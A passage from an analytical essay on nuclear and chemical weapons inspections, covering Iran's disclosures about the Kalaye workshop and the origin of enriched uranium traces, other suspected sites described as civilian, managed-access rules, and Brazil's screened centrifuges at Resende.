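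Iran's admission established that the tests had happened, where and in which years they took place, and what gas was used. In the same letter, Iran acknowledged a laser enrichment programme and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. Neither had taken place in the Kalaye workshop, so the dust collected there could not have revealed them.

Iran had lied for months before admitting to the tests, so its account still needed checking, particularly the parts that limited the offence. It had no detailed technical or accounting reports on the tests to offer, but the man who ran the centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001 spoke to the IAEA and handed over his personal notebooks. Iran also said that the missing 1.9 kg of UF6 was still inside the dismantled equipment. The IAEA reported that inspectors recovered about 650 g of uranium from that equipment in July 2004, about half of what the gas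 had contained. This is good physical evidence that the gas went through these machines, though it does not account for all of it. Some uranium usually stays on metal surfaces, so the shortfall is not in itself evidence of another secret use.

The October letter, which Iran had presented as covering "the full scope of Iranian nuclear activities", was also incomplete. It left out the drawings for a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, and Iran's work on that design. When the Agency raised the matter in January 2004, Iran acknowledged the drawings and said it had neglected to include them for lack of time. The Agency found this "difficult to comprehend".

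### Where the highly enriched uranium came from

Iran had admitted to enriching uranium to 1.2%, but some particles at Kalaye and on its equipment were far more enriched, up to about 70%. If Iran had produced that uranium itself, its secret programme was much larger than it had admitted. If the particles had arrived on second-hand parts, they were evidence of a secret purchase. In February 2004 the Agency warned that until it settled where the particles came from, it would be very difficult to confirm that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

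At that point Iran's explanation did not fit the results well. Parts made in Iran carried mostly LEU, while imported parts carried both LEU and HEU. The particles at Kalaye also differed from those at Natanz, although Iran blamed the same imported parts for both.

The particles enriched to about 36% were the hardest to explain. They came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye, and the amount of contamination suggested "more than just trace quantities" of such uranium. By June the Agency had found them in one other place, on a balancing machine at Farayand Technique, a Kalaye subsidiary near Esfahan. The machine, which workers use to make sure that rotors spin smoothly, had come from the Kalaye workshop. The imported parts carried virtually none of the 36% uranium, so the Agency suggested that the uranium had reached the room and the machine in some other way.

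In its reply, in the IAEA's *Communication du 13 juin 2004 reçue de la mission permanente* (2004), Iran strongly criticized the Agency for drawing early conclusions from a small number of samples, perhaps partly because of outside pressure for premature results. Iran argued that better analysis had since shown that those conclusions had no technical basis, and that more samples would also resolve the question of the 36% particles.

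Iran had a good point about other particles, which were enriched to about 54%. On 15 May the Agency had told Iran that the findings generally supported its claim that these came from imported parts. But Iran's complaint went too far, because the Agency's February report had presented the contamination as a set of discrepancies and unanswered questions and had not concluded that Iran made the HEU. Iran also argued, correctly, that the 36% particles were no longer confined to one room. However, the new location was a machine that had once stood in the workshop, so finding particles there did little to show that foreign parts were responsible. Iran was certain that the contamination was foreign, but maintained that it did not know where the parts had been made.

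By November 2004 the Agency had about 300 samples from sites connected with the centrifuge programme, and it could see more of a pattern.

| Uranium in the particles | Where the Agency mainly found it | How well imported parts explained it in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| About 36% uranium-235 | One room at Kalaye and balancing machines from the workshop | Poorly, because imported parts carried only negligible traces |
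| About 54% uranium-235 | Imported parts and rotors assembled from them, with some at Kalaye | Well, apart from particles in a chemical trap at Natanz, which dated from before the plant began operating |
| LEU | Parts made in Iran, and some imported parts | Possibly, if shared test equipment had spread it |

If workers checked imported and Iranian parts on the same machines, particles could have passed from one to the other without any uranium gas being present, which is a reasonable answer to one of the Agency's questions. The samples from Kalaye and from the imported parts also contained practically no depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment. Producing HEU on the site should have left a good deal of it. Its near absence favours Iran's explanation but cannot rule out all enrichment at Kalaye, because the small tests that Iran had admitted would also have produced some slightly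 depleted uranium.

The Agency needed something to compare the particles with. Its reports did not name the country that most of the parts had come from, calling it only "the State", but diplomats told the Los Angeles Times in February 2004 that inspectors were confident it was Pakistan. They said the parts had come through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology abroad. In June the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the contamination appeared to match uranium enriched at Pakistani plants. The newspaper also described the traces found in 2003 as weapons-grade, which overstates the enrichment of the particles in the Agency's 2004 summary.

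The match was incomplete. The supplier state told the Agency that its material could not plausibly account for all the particles, partly because those found in Iran contained significantly more uranium-236. The Agency had not yet been able to take its own samples in the supplier state, so it was relying on measurements from a government that had an interest in limiting its own blame.

Under one theory, the 36% particles came from used Russian equipment that Pakistan had bought and Khan had later sold to Iran, rather than from Iranian enrichment. Some research reactors outside Iran use uranium enriched to about that level. Radio Farda reported that Michael Levi, then at the Brookings Institution, had told the Washington Post that the general view was that the uranium must have come from Russia. The theory would explain why the uranium did not match Pakistan's own, but it depended on sales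 that the Agency had not confirmed in its 2004 reports.

The Agency moved towards Iran's position in stages. In September 2004 it found that most of the HEU at Kalaye and Natanz matched the contamination on imported parts reasonably well, and thought it plausible that Iran had not produced this uranium at either site. Two months later it judged that the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's statement about the origin of much of the contamination. But it was still investigating whether Iran had enriched the uranium itself, imported undeclared uranium or bought contaminated equipment from suppliers the Agency did not know about.

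In January 2005 an Agency team returned to sites in another member state that Iran had linked to the parts, according to a copy of the Agency's September 2005 report published by the Acronym Institute. Later that year Pakistan supplied centrifuge components for the Agency to sample. By September the Agency judged that, on balance, the results supported a foreign origin for most of the HEU, but it could not reach a firm conclusion about all the contamination. The LEU was especially hard to trace because it had two likely sources. Iran had made a little in its own tests, and imported parts had brought in more.

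In August 2007 Iran and the Agency agreed on a work plan to settle the remaining questions about Iran's past nuclear work. They again recorded that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin for the HEU. The only contamination question they still listed as open concerned a technical university in Tehran. The Agency therefore stopped pursuing the Kalaye particles as a separate issue, although it had not publicly matched each type of particle to its source.

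## Other suspected sites described as civilian, and what inspectors found

Iran falsely described Kalaye as a workshop that never handled uranium. Seven other sites in three countries were also suspected of secret weapons-related work, and their governments either denied it or described the sites as civilian.

| Site | Description offered | Time to access | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lashkar Ab'ad, Iran | Laser research and laser manufacture | Visit in August 2003, samples eight weeks later | Visit, samples, questions about imports | Iran admitted laser enrichment |
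| Al Hakam, Iraq | Animal feed plant | Inspectors entered in 1991 | Visits, then import records | Iraq admitted making biological agents in 1995 |
| Turquzabad, Iran | Warehouses and scrap storage | About five months after Israel named it | Samples | Uranium particles, still unexplained |
| Varamin, Iran | Sodium sulphate extraction | Seven months of refusal, until 2020 | Samples | Uranium particles, still unexplained |
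| Marivan, Iran | Mine work | Seven months of refusal, until 2020 | Samples | Uranium particles; Agency stopped pursuing the matter |
| Kolahdouz, Iran | No nuclear activity | Visit on 5 October 2003, soon after press reports | Visit, samples | No enrichment work seen |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea | No nuclear activity | About nine months after press reports | Two US visits | Empty tunnels |

### Descriptions that were partly true

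Inspectors first saw the laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad on 12 August 2003, during the same mission in which they took samples at Kalaye. Iranian officials said the laboratory had originally worked on laser fusion and spectroscopy (the study of how matter absorbs and emits light) and had since turned to developing and making copper vapour lasers.

Lasers can also enrich uranium. In the method Iran was using, operators vaporise uranium metal in a vacuum vessel and shine a laser on the vapour, tuned to a colour that uranium-235 atoms absorb and uranium-238 atoms do not. The light strips electrons from the uranium-235 atoms, and a charged plate then collects those atoms. Copper vapour lasers power the tunable lasers, so the equipment Iran described could be used for enrichment as well as for innocent purposes.

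The Agency asked to take samples, and asked Iran to confirm that it had never enriched uranium with lasers, there or anywhere else. According to the IAEA, Iran replied in a letter of 19 August that it currently had no programme for laser isotope separation, and mentioned a student's thesis on the spectroscopy of another gas. The reply did not address past enrichment, but its statement about the present may have been accurate, since Iran later said it had dismantled the enrichment equipment in May.

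In early October Iran acknowledged importing a spectroscopy laboratory in 1992 and a large vacuum vessel in 2000, but said both were only for spectroscopic studies. Inspectors took their samples on 6 October and, on the same trip, found the vessel, about five metres long, in a warehouse at an agricultural and medical centre in Karaj. Iran said the vessel had never been used and was going back to the manufacturer. By the end of the month Iran had admitted that Lashkar Ab'ad had contained a pilot plant for laser enrichment. Iran had used the vessel there from October 2002 to January 2003 in experiments with 22 kg of undeclared uranium metal.

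Iran made this admission before the Agency reported any sample results, as part of the wider disclosure that included Kalaye. The site did do spectroscopy, however. Under a 1991 contract, Iran had bought one laboratory to study the spectrum of uranium metal and another to enrich uranium in milligram amounts. An inspector who checked only whether the site did spectroscopy could have confirmed its description without detecting the violation.

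Iraq told the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, that its Al Hakam plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad made single-cell protein for animal feed. Fermenters that grow microbes for feed can also grow anthrax. UNSCOM first visited in 1991, but Iraq maintained its description for almost four years, and access to the building was not enough to disprove it. The strongest evidence came from suppliers' records rather than from inspections of the plant. The records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents at Al Hakam, and UNSCOM supervised the plant's destruction the following year.

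### Turquzabad and the older Iranian sites

On 27 September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment in a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2019), in *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*, used satellite images to reconstruct what happened there. Shipping containers left the site over the summer of 2018, and almost all were gone a week before the speech. From mid-December someone spread soil or crushed rock over places where containers had stood, then piled rubble on top. The piles were largest on 19 February 2019, three days before inspectors arrived.

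Most of this delay was due to the Agency rather than Iran. Israel had given the Agency its information while containers were still on the site, but the Agency did not ask Iran about the place until early 2019. Yukiya Amano, then its Director General, stressed the Agency's independence and the need to review information from third parties rigorously. That caution kept the Agency from acting on behalf of Israeli intelligence, but it probably also meant that inspectors lost the chance to examine the containers. Once the Agency asked, it could use complementary access because Iran was then provisionally applying the Additional Protocol.

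The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Two of them reportedly dated from 2004 or earlier. Chemical processing removes the elements that uranium decays into, and these build up again at a known rate, so analysts can estimate when the material was last purified. An early date is more consistent with old equipment stored at the site than with recent work there.

Iran is often said to have called Turquzabad a carpet-cleaning plant. Albright and colleagues attribute this description to Iran but cite no source and name no official, and the watch-factory story about Kalaye has the same weakness. Iran's formal account, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), describes an industrial area of warehouses and depots for goods such as detergents, food, textiles, tyres and scrap, but does not mention carpet cleaning.

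Diplomats told Reuters that the Agency had found uranium at two more sites, which it inspected in August and September 2020. The Algemeiner's *IAEA Found Uranium Traces at Two Sites Iran Barred It From*, a reprint of the Reuters report, says Iran had barred access for seven months. The Agency suspected that one site, Varamin, had been used to convert uranium from one chemical form to another, and that the other, Marivan, had been used for explosive tests.

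On 31 May 2025 the Agency gave its fullest assessment of these places. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarises the Agency's conclusion that Varamin, Marivan and a third site, Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared "structured nuclear programme". The Agency also judged that Iran had stored material or equipment from that programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, but did not know where it was now. The paper recommends that the Board censure Iran and that European governments bring back UN sanctions, so it is advocacy as well as analysis.

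Iran had cleared the ground at Lavisan-Shian so thoroughly by the time inspectors arrived in June 2004 that they could take no useful environmental samples. Iran said the city had taken the land for an expressway. In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that it no longer regarded the issue as outstanding, though it still thought undeclared nuclear work had taken place there. The IAEA (2025) explained that it had stopped pursuing the issue because Iran was providing little information, the site had been levelled and too much time had passed. It also stopped pursuing Marivan, but did not call either matter resolved.

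### Iran's explanations for the uranium

Iran has explained the uranium in several ways. In 2019 Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for its atomic energy organisation, said that a private company owned the Turquzabad site and that "particles can fly anywhere". Diplomats said that after the 2020 inspections Iran blamed the uranium at Varamin and Marivan on contaminated equipment from another site, but the Agency compared the particles and they did not match.

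In December 2022 Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, said inspectors had visited a cattle farm, an abandoned mine and a landfill. According to AFP's *Iran says uranium traces came in waste from abroad* (2022), he said the uranium traces in the landfill samples came from waste that had entered Iran from Iraq and other countries. This is possible, because contaminated scrap sometimes crosses borders, but it would not explain uranium at a farm or a mine.

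Eslami's labels are also hard to match with Iran's later account. In 2025 Iran said that it had assigned buildings at Marivan to mine work and that Turquzabad stored scrap. That leaves Varamin as the farm, but the same account described it as a former plant for extracting sodium sulphate. Both descriptions could be true, since Iran said the extraction ended in 2004 and the site could have become a farm afterwards. But the Agency was asking what had happened at these places around 2003, which could not be determined from their use in 2022.

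By 2025 Iran was saying its security services had found clues that someone had deliberately contaminated Turquzabad and Varamin, and it offered the Agency more information about a sabotage network. Iran's published reply gives no evidence that anyone planted uranium, although Israel might have been able to, since it had seized a large set of nuclear files in Tehran.

Iran's best objection was to the Agency's sources. It said that the case rested on photographs and documents from Israel, its "arch enemy", and that a single poor satellite image could not prove that containers had moved from Varamin to Turquzabad. It also argued that failing to find sodium sulphate at Varamin did not prove that nobody had extracted it there. That is a fair point, because the chemical dissolves in water and inspectors arrived 16 years after the work supposedly stopped. These objections weaken the Agency's detailed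 account of what happened at each site, but they do much less to weaken the uranium evidence, which the Agency's own inspectors collected.

Iran also explained the physical changes, saying that a tenant had made minor alterations to the land at Turquzabad before handing it back, and that scavengers had demolished an abandoned building at Marivan for its iron. Each explanation is ordinary enough, as the new laboratory at Kalaye was, but to believe them all the Agency would have to accept a series of convenient coincidences.

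In June 2025 the IAEA's Board noted the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Board's resolution (IAEA, 2025) leaves Marivan off that list, although inspectors had found uranium there too. The Board found Iran in non-compliance, while Iran maintained that it had declared everything. A year later, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had not engaged with it on these questions during the reporting period.

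### Suspicions that visits did not support

In 2003, press and other open sources reported that Iran was enriching uranium at an industrial complex in Kolahdouz, in western Tehran. Iran denied any nuclear activity there. On 5 October, it let inspectors into three locations that the IAEA had matched to the reports. The IAEA said the inspectors saw no work they could link to enrichment and took environmental samples. Its November report included no results from the samples.

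The visit only moderately supported Iran's denial, because inspectors who walked through the whole Kalaye workshop in May had also seen no evidence of uranium. Even so, Kolahdouz shows that inspectors could follow up a specific public allegation against a government that was hiding other enrichment work and find nothing.

Kumchang-ri was a large tunnel complex in North Korea. In August 1998, American newspapers reported that US intelligence suspected it held a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea denied this and at first demanded a large payment to allow a visit. After months of talks, a US team visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the complex contained neither a reactor nor an extraction plant and was poorly suited to both, though it did not rule out every other nuclear use. A second team visited in May 2000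 and found little change.

The tunnels that had caused alarm were empty, although later events confirmed that North Korea did have a secret nuclear programme. Its reluctance to let foreigners in had looked like evidence of guilt, but a secretive state may have military reasons to keep them out and may also see a chance to charge for entry.

### The state of access in Iran in late 2026

The Agency is now in a much worse position in Iran than it was in 2003. It stopped its inspections when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, the United States bombed three of them. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Iran and the Agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel began further attacks on 28 February 2026, and the Agency stopped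 inspections again.

The IAEA inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the first week of June 2026. It returned in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that these had been the only inspections of the past quarter. Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The agency cannot say how much of it remains or where all of it is.

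Since February 2021, the Agency has also no longer had access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, work of the kind it once hid at Kalaye. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month, so inspectors have had no complementary access to undeclared places either. The Agency does not even know the precise location of one enrichment plant that Iran has declared, at Isfahan.

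On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and that the finding behind it concerned the older uranium traces, not the bombed plants. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, replied that air strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. In November he said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

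Iran's safety argument is strong while the war continues, but it does not fully explain which sites inspectors have visited. The Agency listed 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had left untouched, and according to its June 2026 report, inspectors had visited only the three units at Bushehr. Iran had reported attacks on the Bushehr site as recently as April. It has also cited "essential security considerations", and it could reasonably fear that a detailed account of what had survived would help an enemy choose targets. Iran could genuinely have this fear and still be using it to hide uranium.

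### Why these cases cannot give a rate of deception

Five of the seven descriptions in the table either failed or left uranium unexplained. These sites are not a fair sample, so that proportion can't be used to estimate how often civilian descriptions of suspected sites are false.

Inspectors usually visit an undeclared site because they already have information against it. A discovery leads to reports, resolutions and years of press coverage, but there is usually very little of this when inspectors receive a satisfactory answer. The Agency also keeps the details of its inspections confidential. Arab News' *IAEA found uranium traces at Iran ‘atomic warehouse’* (2019) quotes a senior diplomat as saying of the questions about Turquzabad that the Agency "has these cases in many other situations", but few outsiders could name those other cases.

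Suppose inspectors question the descriptions of 100 sites, and ten are false. They expose eight of the ten, and all eight become public. Of the 90 accurately described sites, people write about only two. Eight of the ten descriptions in the public record would then be false, although the true rate was one in ten.

The record also omits covers that worked. In the example, two false descriptions survive inspection, and there may be others that nobody ever questioned. This omission makes deception look too rare, while the first makes it look too common, and nobody outside the inspectorates has the figures to tell which effect is larger. The Iranian cases are also not independent of one another, because the same government answered for all of them and admitted to Kalaye and Lashkar Ab'ad as part of the same decision.

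The same problem makes the warning signs hard to judge, because honest owners rarely appear in the public record. The rebuilding before sampling at Kalaye and the rubble at Turquzabad are suspicious, but to know how suspicious, an inspector would need to know how often honest owners renovate, clear land or lose keys while an inspection is pending.

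## How inspection treaties protect genuine trade secrets

Companies that enrich uranium for power reactors keep their centrifuge designs secret from competitors and from governments that might want a bomb, but international inspectors have visited their centrifuge halls since the 1980s. By October 2004, the IAEA was inspecting ten centrifuge facilities besides a new one in Brazil that was in dispute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). These inspections were possible because inspectors and owners agreed in advance on what inspectors would see. Later treaties made such agreements a general procedure called managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits but can still answer their question.

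### Managed access under the Additional Protocol

Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol allows a state to request managed access for three reasons: to stop information useful for making weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The Agency must then make arrangements with the state. But those arrangements may not stop the Agency from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to resolve a question about the state's declarations.

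A state can identify the sensitive parts of a site in its declaration, long before any visit, or when inspectors give notice. It then proposes limits, such as a cover over one machine or a fixed route through a building. The inspectors consider whether each limit would keep them from finding out what they came to learn. If they want to know whether a workshop has handled uranium, a sheet over a control panel would hinder them very little, while a ban on wiping the floor for samples could make the visit useless. Under Article 5, a state that cannot let inspectors into a place they have named for sampling must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy them at neighbouring places or by other means.

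The Protocol does not define "credible assurance", and it gives nobody at the site the power to decide whether a proposed limit is acceptable. A state acting in good faith can agree on terms in an afternoon, but Article 7 sets no deadline, so a state that wants more time can keep negotiating.

The Protocol's preamble, as published by the UK government (2024), requires the Agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and keep its activities to the minimum consistent with its purpose. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, lists managed access on request among the Agency's duties.

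Inspection treaties are between states, so a private company depends on its government to represent it. In the United States, the owner of a declared site can ask the government to negotiate managed access procedures with the IAEA for that site alone, under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Subsidiary arrangements*. The company can then explain its secrets to US officials beforehand instead of arguing about them when inspectors arrive.

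### The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for an accused site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more detailed rules for a more hostile situation, in which one member state suspects another of cheating. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that the suspicious state can request a "challenge inspection" of any facility, declared or undeclared. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets out the procedure almost hour by hour.

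The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. It must bring them to the site within 36 hours of their arrival, and the two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on a perimeter. Access must begin within 108 hours of arrival. Four and a half days is long enough to move a lot of equipment, so the treaty also requires monitoring of the exits. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the state must begin recording vehicles that leave the site. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph traffic, inspect departing vehicles under managed access, and sample air and soil in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the site. They may not search people or private cars as they leave, so someone could still carry out a document or a small part.

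Before the inspectors enter, the host briefs them and may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors then write a plan listing the places they want to see, and the host can propose changes to it at any stage. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional duties regarding property and searches. It may also protect national security, but it may not use either ground to conceal a violation.

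A ban on pretexts does little by itself, because a state that is concealing a violation will deny that its reason for limiting access is a pretext. Two other duties are more useful. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of settling the concern, and to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It could lift part of a cover, for example, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may refuse to lift the cover, but the duty to try to settle the concern another way still applies.

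The treaty lists measures a host may use to protect its secrets. Their cost to the inspectors depends on what they are looking for.

| Protective measure | What inspectors can still learn | When it could hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Covering equipment, stores or displays | What stands around the covered object, and how the host accounts for it | The covered object is the one under suspicion |
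| Removing papers and logging off computers | Physical evidence in the plant | The proof lies in production records |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals and what they break down into | Whether known agents were present | The agent is new and on no list |
| Letting inspectors choose a set number of buildings | The contents of those buildings | The violation occupies one small building |
| Admitting only one inspector to an area | What that inspector sees | The finding is disputed and nobody else saw the evidence |

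The limit on sample analysis protects a chemical company well, because the laboratory reports only whether certain substances are present, and nothing about the company's own products. But the treaty bans toxic chemicals made as weapons whether or not they are on its lists. Member states agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only in 2019, a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. Until then, a test restricted to listed chemicals could have missed them.

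If one of a site's ten buildings contains evidence of a violation, inspectors who pick three at random have a 30% chance of entering it. If three of the ten contain evidence, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to about 71%. The method therefore works much better against a large operation than a small one. It also depends on the inspectors choosing the buildings, since a host could always leave out any that contain evidence.

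After the visit, the inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. A host that hides too much therefore risks an official finding that it did so. The host sees a draft of the report and may mark information that it thinks should not circulate, but the treaty organisation's secretariat makes the final decision. Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

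In the Convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. Governments have practised the procedure in exercises, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state determined to abuse it.

### Visits to commercial centrifuge halls

The owners of centrifuge plants had to solve a similar problem earlier. In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, Walker (2017) reconstructed the negotiations from released American, British and German documents. He found that disputes, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade before the project began in the early 1980s. The project brought together Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

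There were serious arguments both for and against letting inspectors into the centrifuge hall. An inspector who learned how an advanced centrifuge worked could help a competitor, or a government that wanted weapons. But inspectors who stayed outside could measure only the uranium that the operator brought past them. They could fail to notice if the operator reconnected the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium and fed them from an undeclared supply.

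The owners, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, also struggled to form a common position, even though they enriched uranium together under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Walker found that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle separate terms with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo. He concluded that the partnership slowed the work, but that the partnership and the limited access it helped to negotiate probably did more against proliferation than a separate Dutch deal would have done.

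According to Squassoni and Fite in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, the project settled on two kinds of inspection for plants that declare an enrichment of 5% or less. Inspectors do much of their work outside the centrifuge hall, weighing and sampling the cylinders of uranium gas that enter and leave the plant. They also make "limited frequency unannounced access" visits to the hall itself, to check that nobody is enriching uranium beyond the declared level. At a moderate-sized plant, they make four to twelve of these visits a year, and the operator has two hours to let them in.

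Two hours gives the operator time to arrange escorts and cover a few sensitive items, but very little time to repipe a cascade and remove the evidence. Once inside, inspectors follow an agreed route, and they do not see into the centrifuge casings. They compare the pipes and valves with the layout on record, and they can take samples or hold radiation instruments against a pipe to check the enrichment of the gas in it.

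The arrangement works because inspectors can mostly find the evidence they need without seeing inside the centrifuge casing, where the rotor, bearings and materials that interest competitors are. To make highly enriched uranium, an operator would usually have to change things outside the casing, by altering connections, adding a place to feed or withdraw gas, or running richer gas through the pipes.

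The separation is not complete. According to Squassoni and Fite, critics of the system object that the IAEA does not verify how much enrichment each machine can do. Suppose an operator declares that each of its 1,000 machines does five units of enrichment work a year, when each really does six. The plant then has 1,000 spare units a year, a sixth of its true capacity, which the operator could use on undeclared uranium. Inspectors could close this gap by measuring the machines' performance, but that is one of the facts a competitor would most like to have.

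### Brazil's screens at Resende

Brazil tested this compromise in 2004 with a new enrichment plant at Resende. The navy had designed the centrifuges, and a state-owned company was to run the plant. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* reports that when inspectors arrived in April, Brazil stopped them from viewing many of the centrifuge components. Walls and coverings hid some of the equipment, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, and Brazil admitted that it had put up covers to protect proprietary technology.

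Brazil said its centrifuges ran on two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that this gave them a significant commercial advantage. The science minister, Eduardo Campos, said Brazil would protect its technology "as all countries in the world do", according to EBC's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004). Brazil first argued that inspectors needed to see only what went into the plant and what came out, but the IAEA wanted to see the hall. The two-hour rule made the dispute worse, because Brazil reportedly feared it could not cover the sensitive parts in that time and so wanted permanent covers.

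The two sides then tested the restrictions before agreeing to them. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reports that three inspectors accepted Brazil's restrictions for one visit on 18 October and entered the plant the next day, partly to find out whether the restrictions would impede their work. They saw pipes and valves but not other centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). They returned on 16 November, and on 25 November ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow "credible inspections" and protect what was commercially sensitive.

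Under the apparent terms described by Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. In return, the IAEA planned extra surveillance and containment measures, usually cameras and seals, where gas enters and leaves the cascades. Inspectors could therefore check the piping against Brazil's design information and follow the uranium through the plant, but they could not examine the bearings, measure the machines' performance or tell where the design had come from.

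Some critics doubted that the secret was commercial. They said that Urenco, the European enrichment company, had tried a similar bearing design and dropped it as inefficient. Others suspected that Brazil had obtained its technology covertly from Germany or Pakistan. In the Wisconsin Project's copy of *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, Milhollin and Palmer (2004) argue that Brazil was more likely hiding the origin of its centrifuges than guarding against leaks by inspectors. They point to Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Brazil arrested him in 1996, when Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq. They say there is evidence that he helped Brazil too.

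If they were right, Brazil's stated reason was false, but it was hiding an embarrassing purchase, not the production of bomb material. The compromise did not depend on which explanation was true, because inspectors could follow the uranium whether the covers hid an original bearing design or a stolen one. This helped the IAEA, but in 2004 the agency was also trying to trace the black market in centrifuges, and the covers may have hidden evidence about that.

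Milhollin and Palmer also warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and others. A government with something to hide could cite Brazil and demand the same screens. The Brazilian ambassador José Maurício Bustani replied that it was "unacceptable" to compare Brazil with countries that had recently admitted secret nuclear work. Brazil had run a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, but it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Squassoni and Fite saw no reason in 2005 to question its basic commitment to forgoing nuclear weapons. Still, if an inspectorate accepts screens from one country because it trusts that country, it will have trouble explaining why it refuses them to the next.

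The critics had a stronger case against screens alone than against the whole agreement. Along with its screens, Brazil accepted extra surveillance and an obligation to redesign later machines, so a government that wanted the same treatment would have to accept the same conditions. Brazil's comments about a future Additional Protocol were arguably more worrying. Squassoni and Fite report that it wanted a national security exclusion like the one in the American protocol. An exclusion removes a place from inspection altogether, whereas under managed access the state still has to satisfy the inspectors.

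Timing also helped the inspectors at Resende. The dispute delayed the start of operations, as the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported, and Brazil had not yet put uranium gas into the plant. Months of argument therefore held back Brazil's production without destroying any evidence of past enrichment there, whereas delay at Kalaye had given Iran time to rebuild.

### Cameras at Iran's centrifuge workshops

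In January 2004 Iran let IAEA inspectors into military sites to take environmental samples at workshops that had made centrifuge components (IAEA, 2004). *Comments and Explanatory Notes by the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2004), a statement by Iran that the Agency circulated, later described this as "full and unrestricted access". The IAEA's *Secretariat response to Comments and Explanatory notes provided by Iran* (2004), dated 30 March, said that Iran had "managed" the visit, because inspectors could not take photographs with IAEA cameras or use their own electronic equipment. It added that Iran had given access as an act of transparency and that the Agency meant no criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Restricted Inspectors, IAEA Says* left out this last remark, which made the dispute look sharper than it was.

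The restriction probably did little harm to the main purpose of the visit. The inspectors had come to collect dust samples, as a Reuters report in Dawn explained, and that requires no electronics. But they lost an independent record of the rooms and machines, which would have helped if Iran had later moved equipment or put up new walls. The Agency's wording leaves open whether Iran offered the use of its own cameras. That would have been better than nothing, but Iran would then have controlled the pictures.

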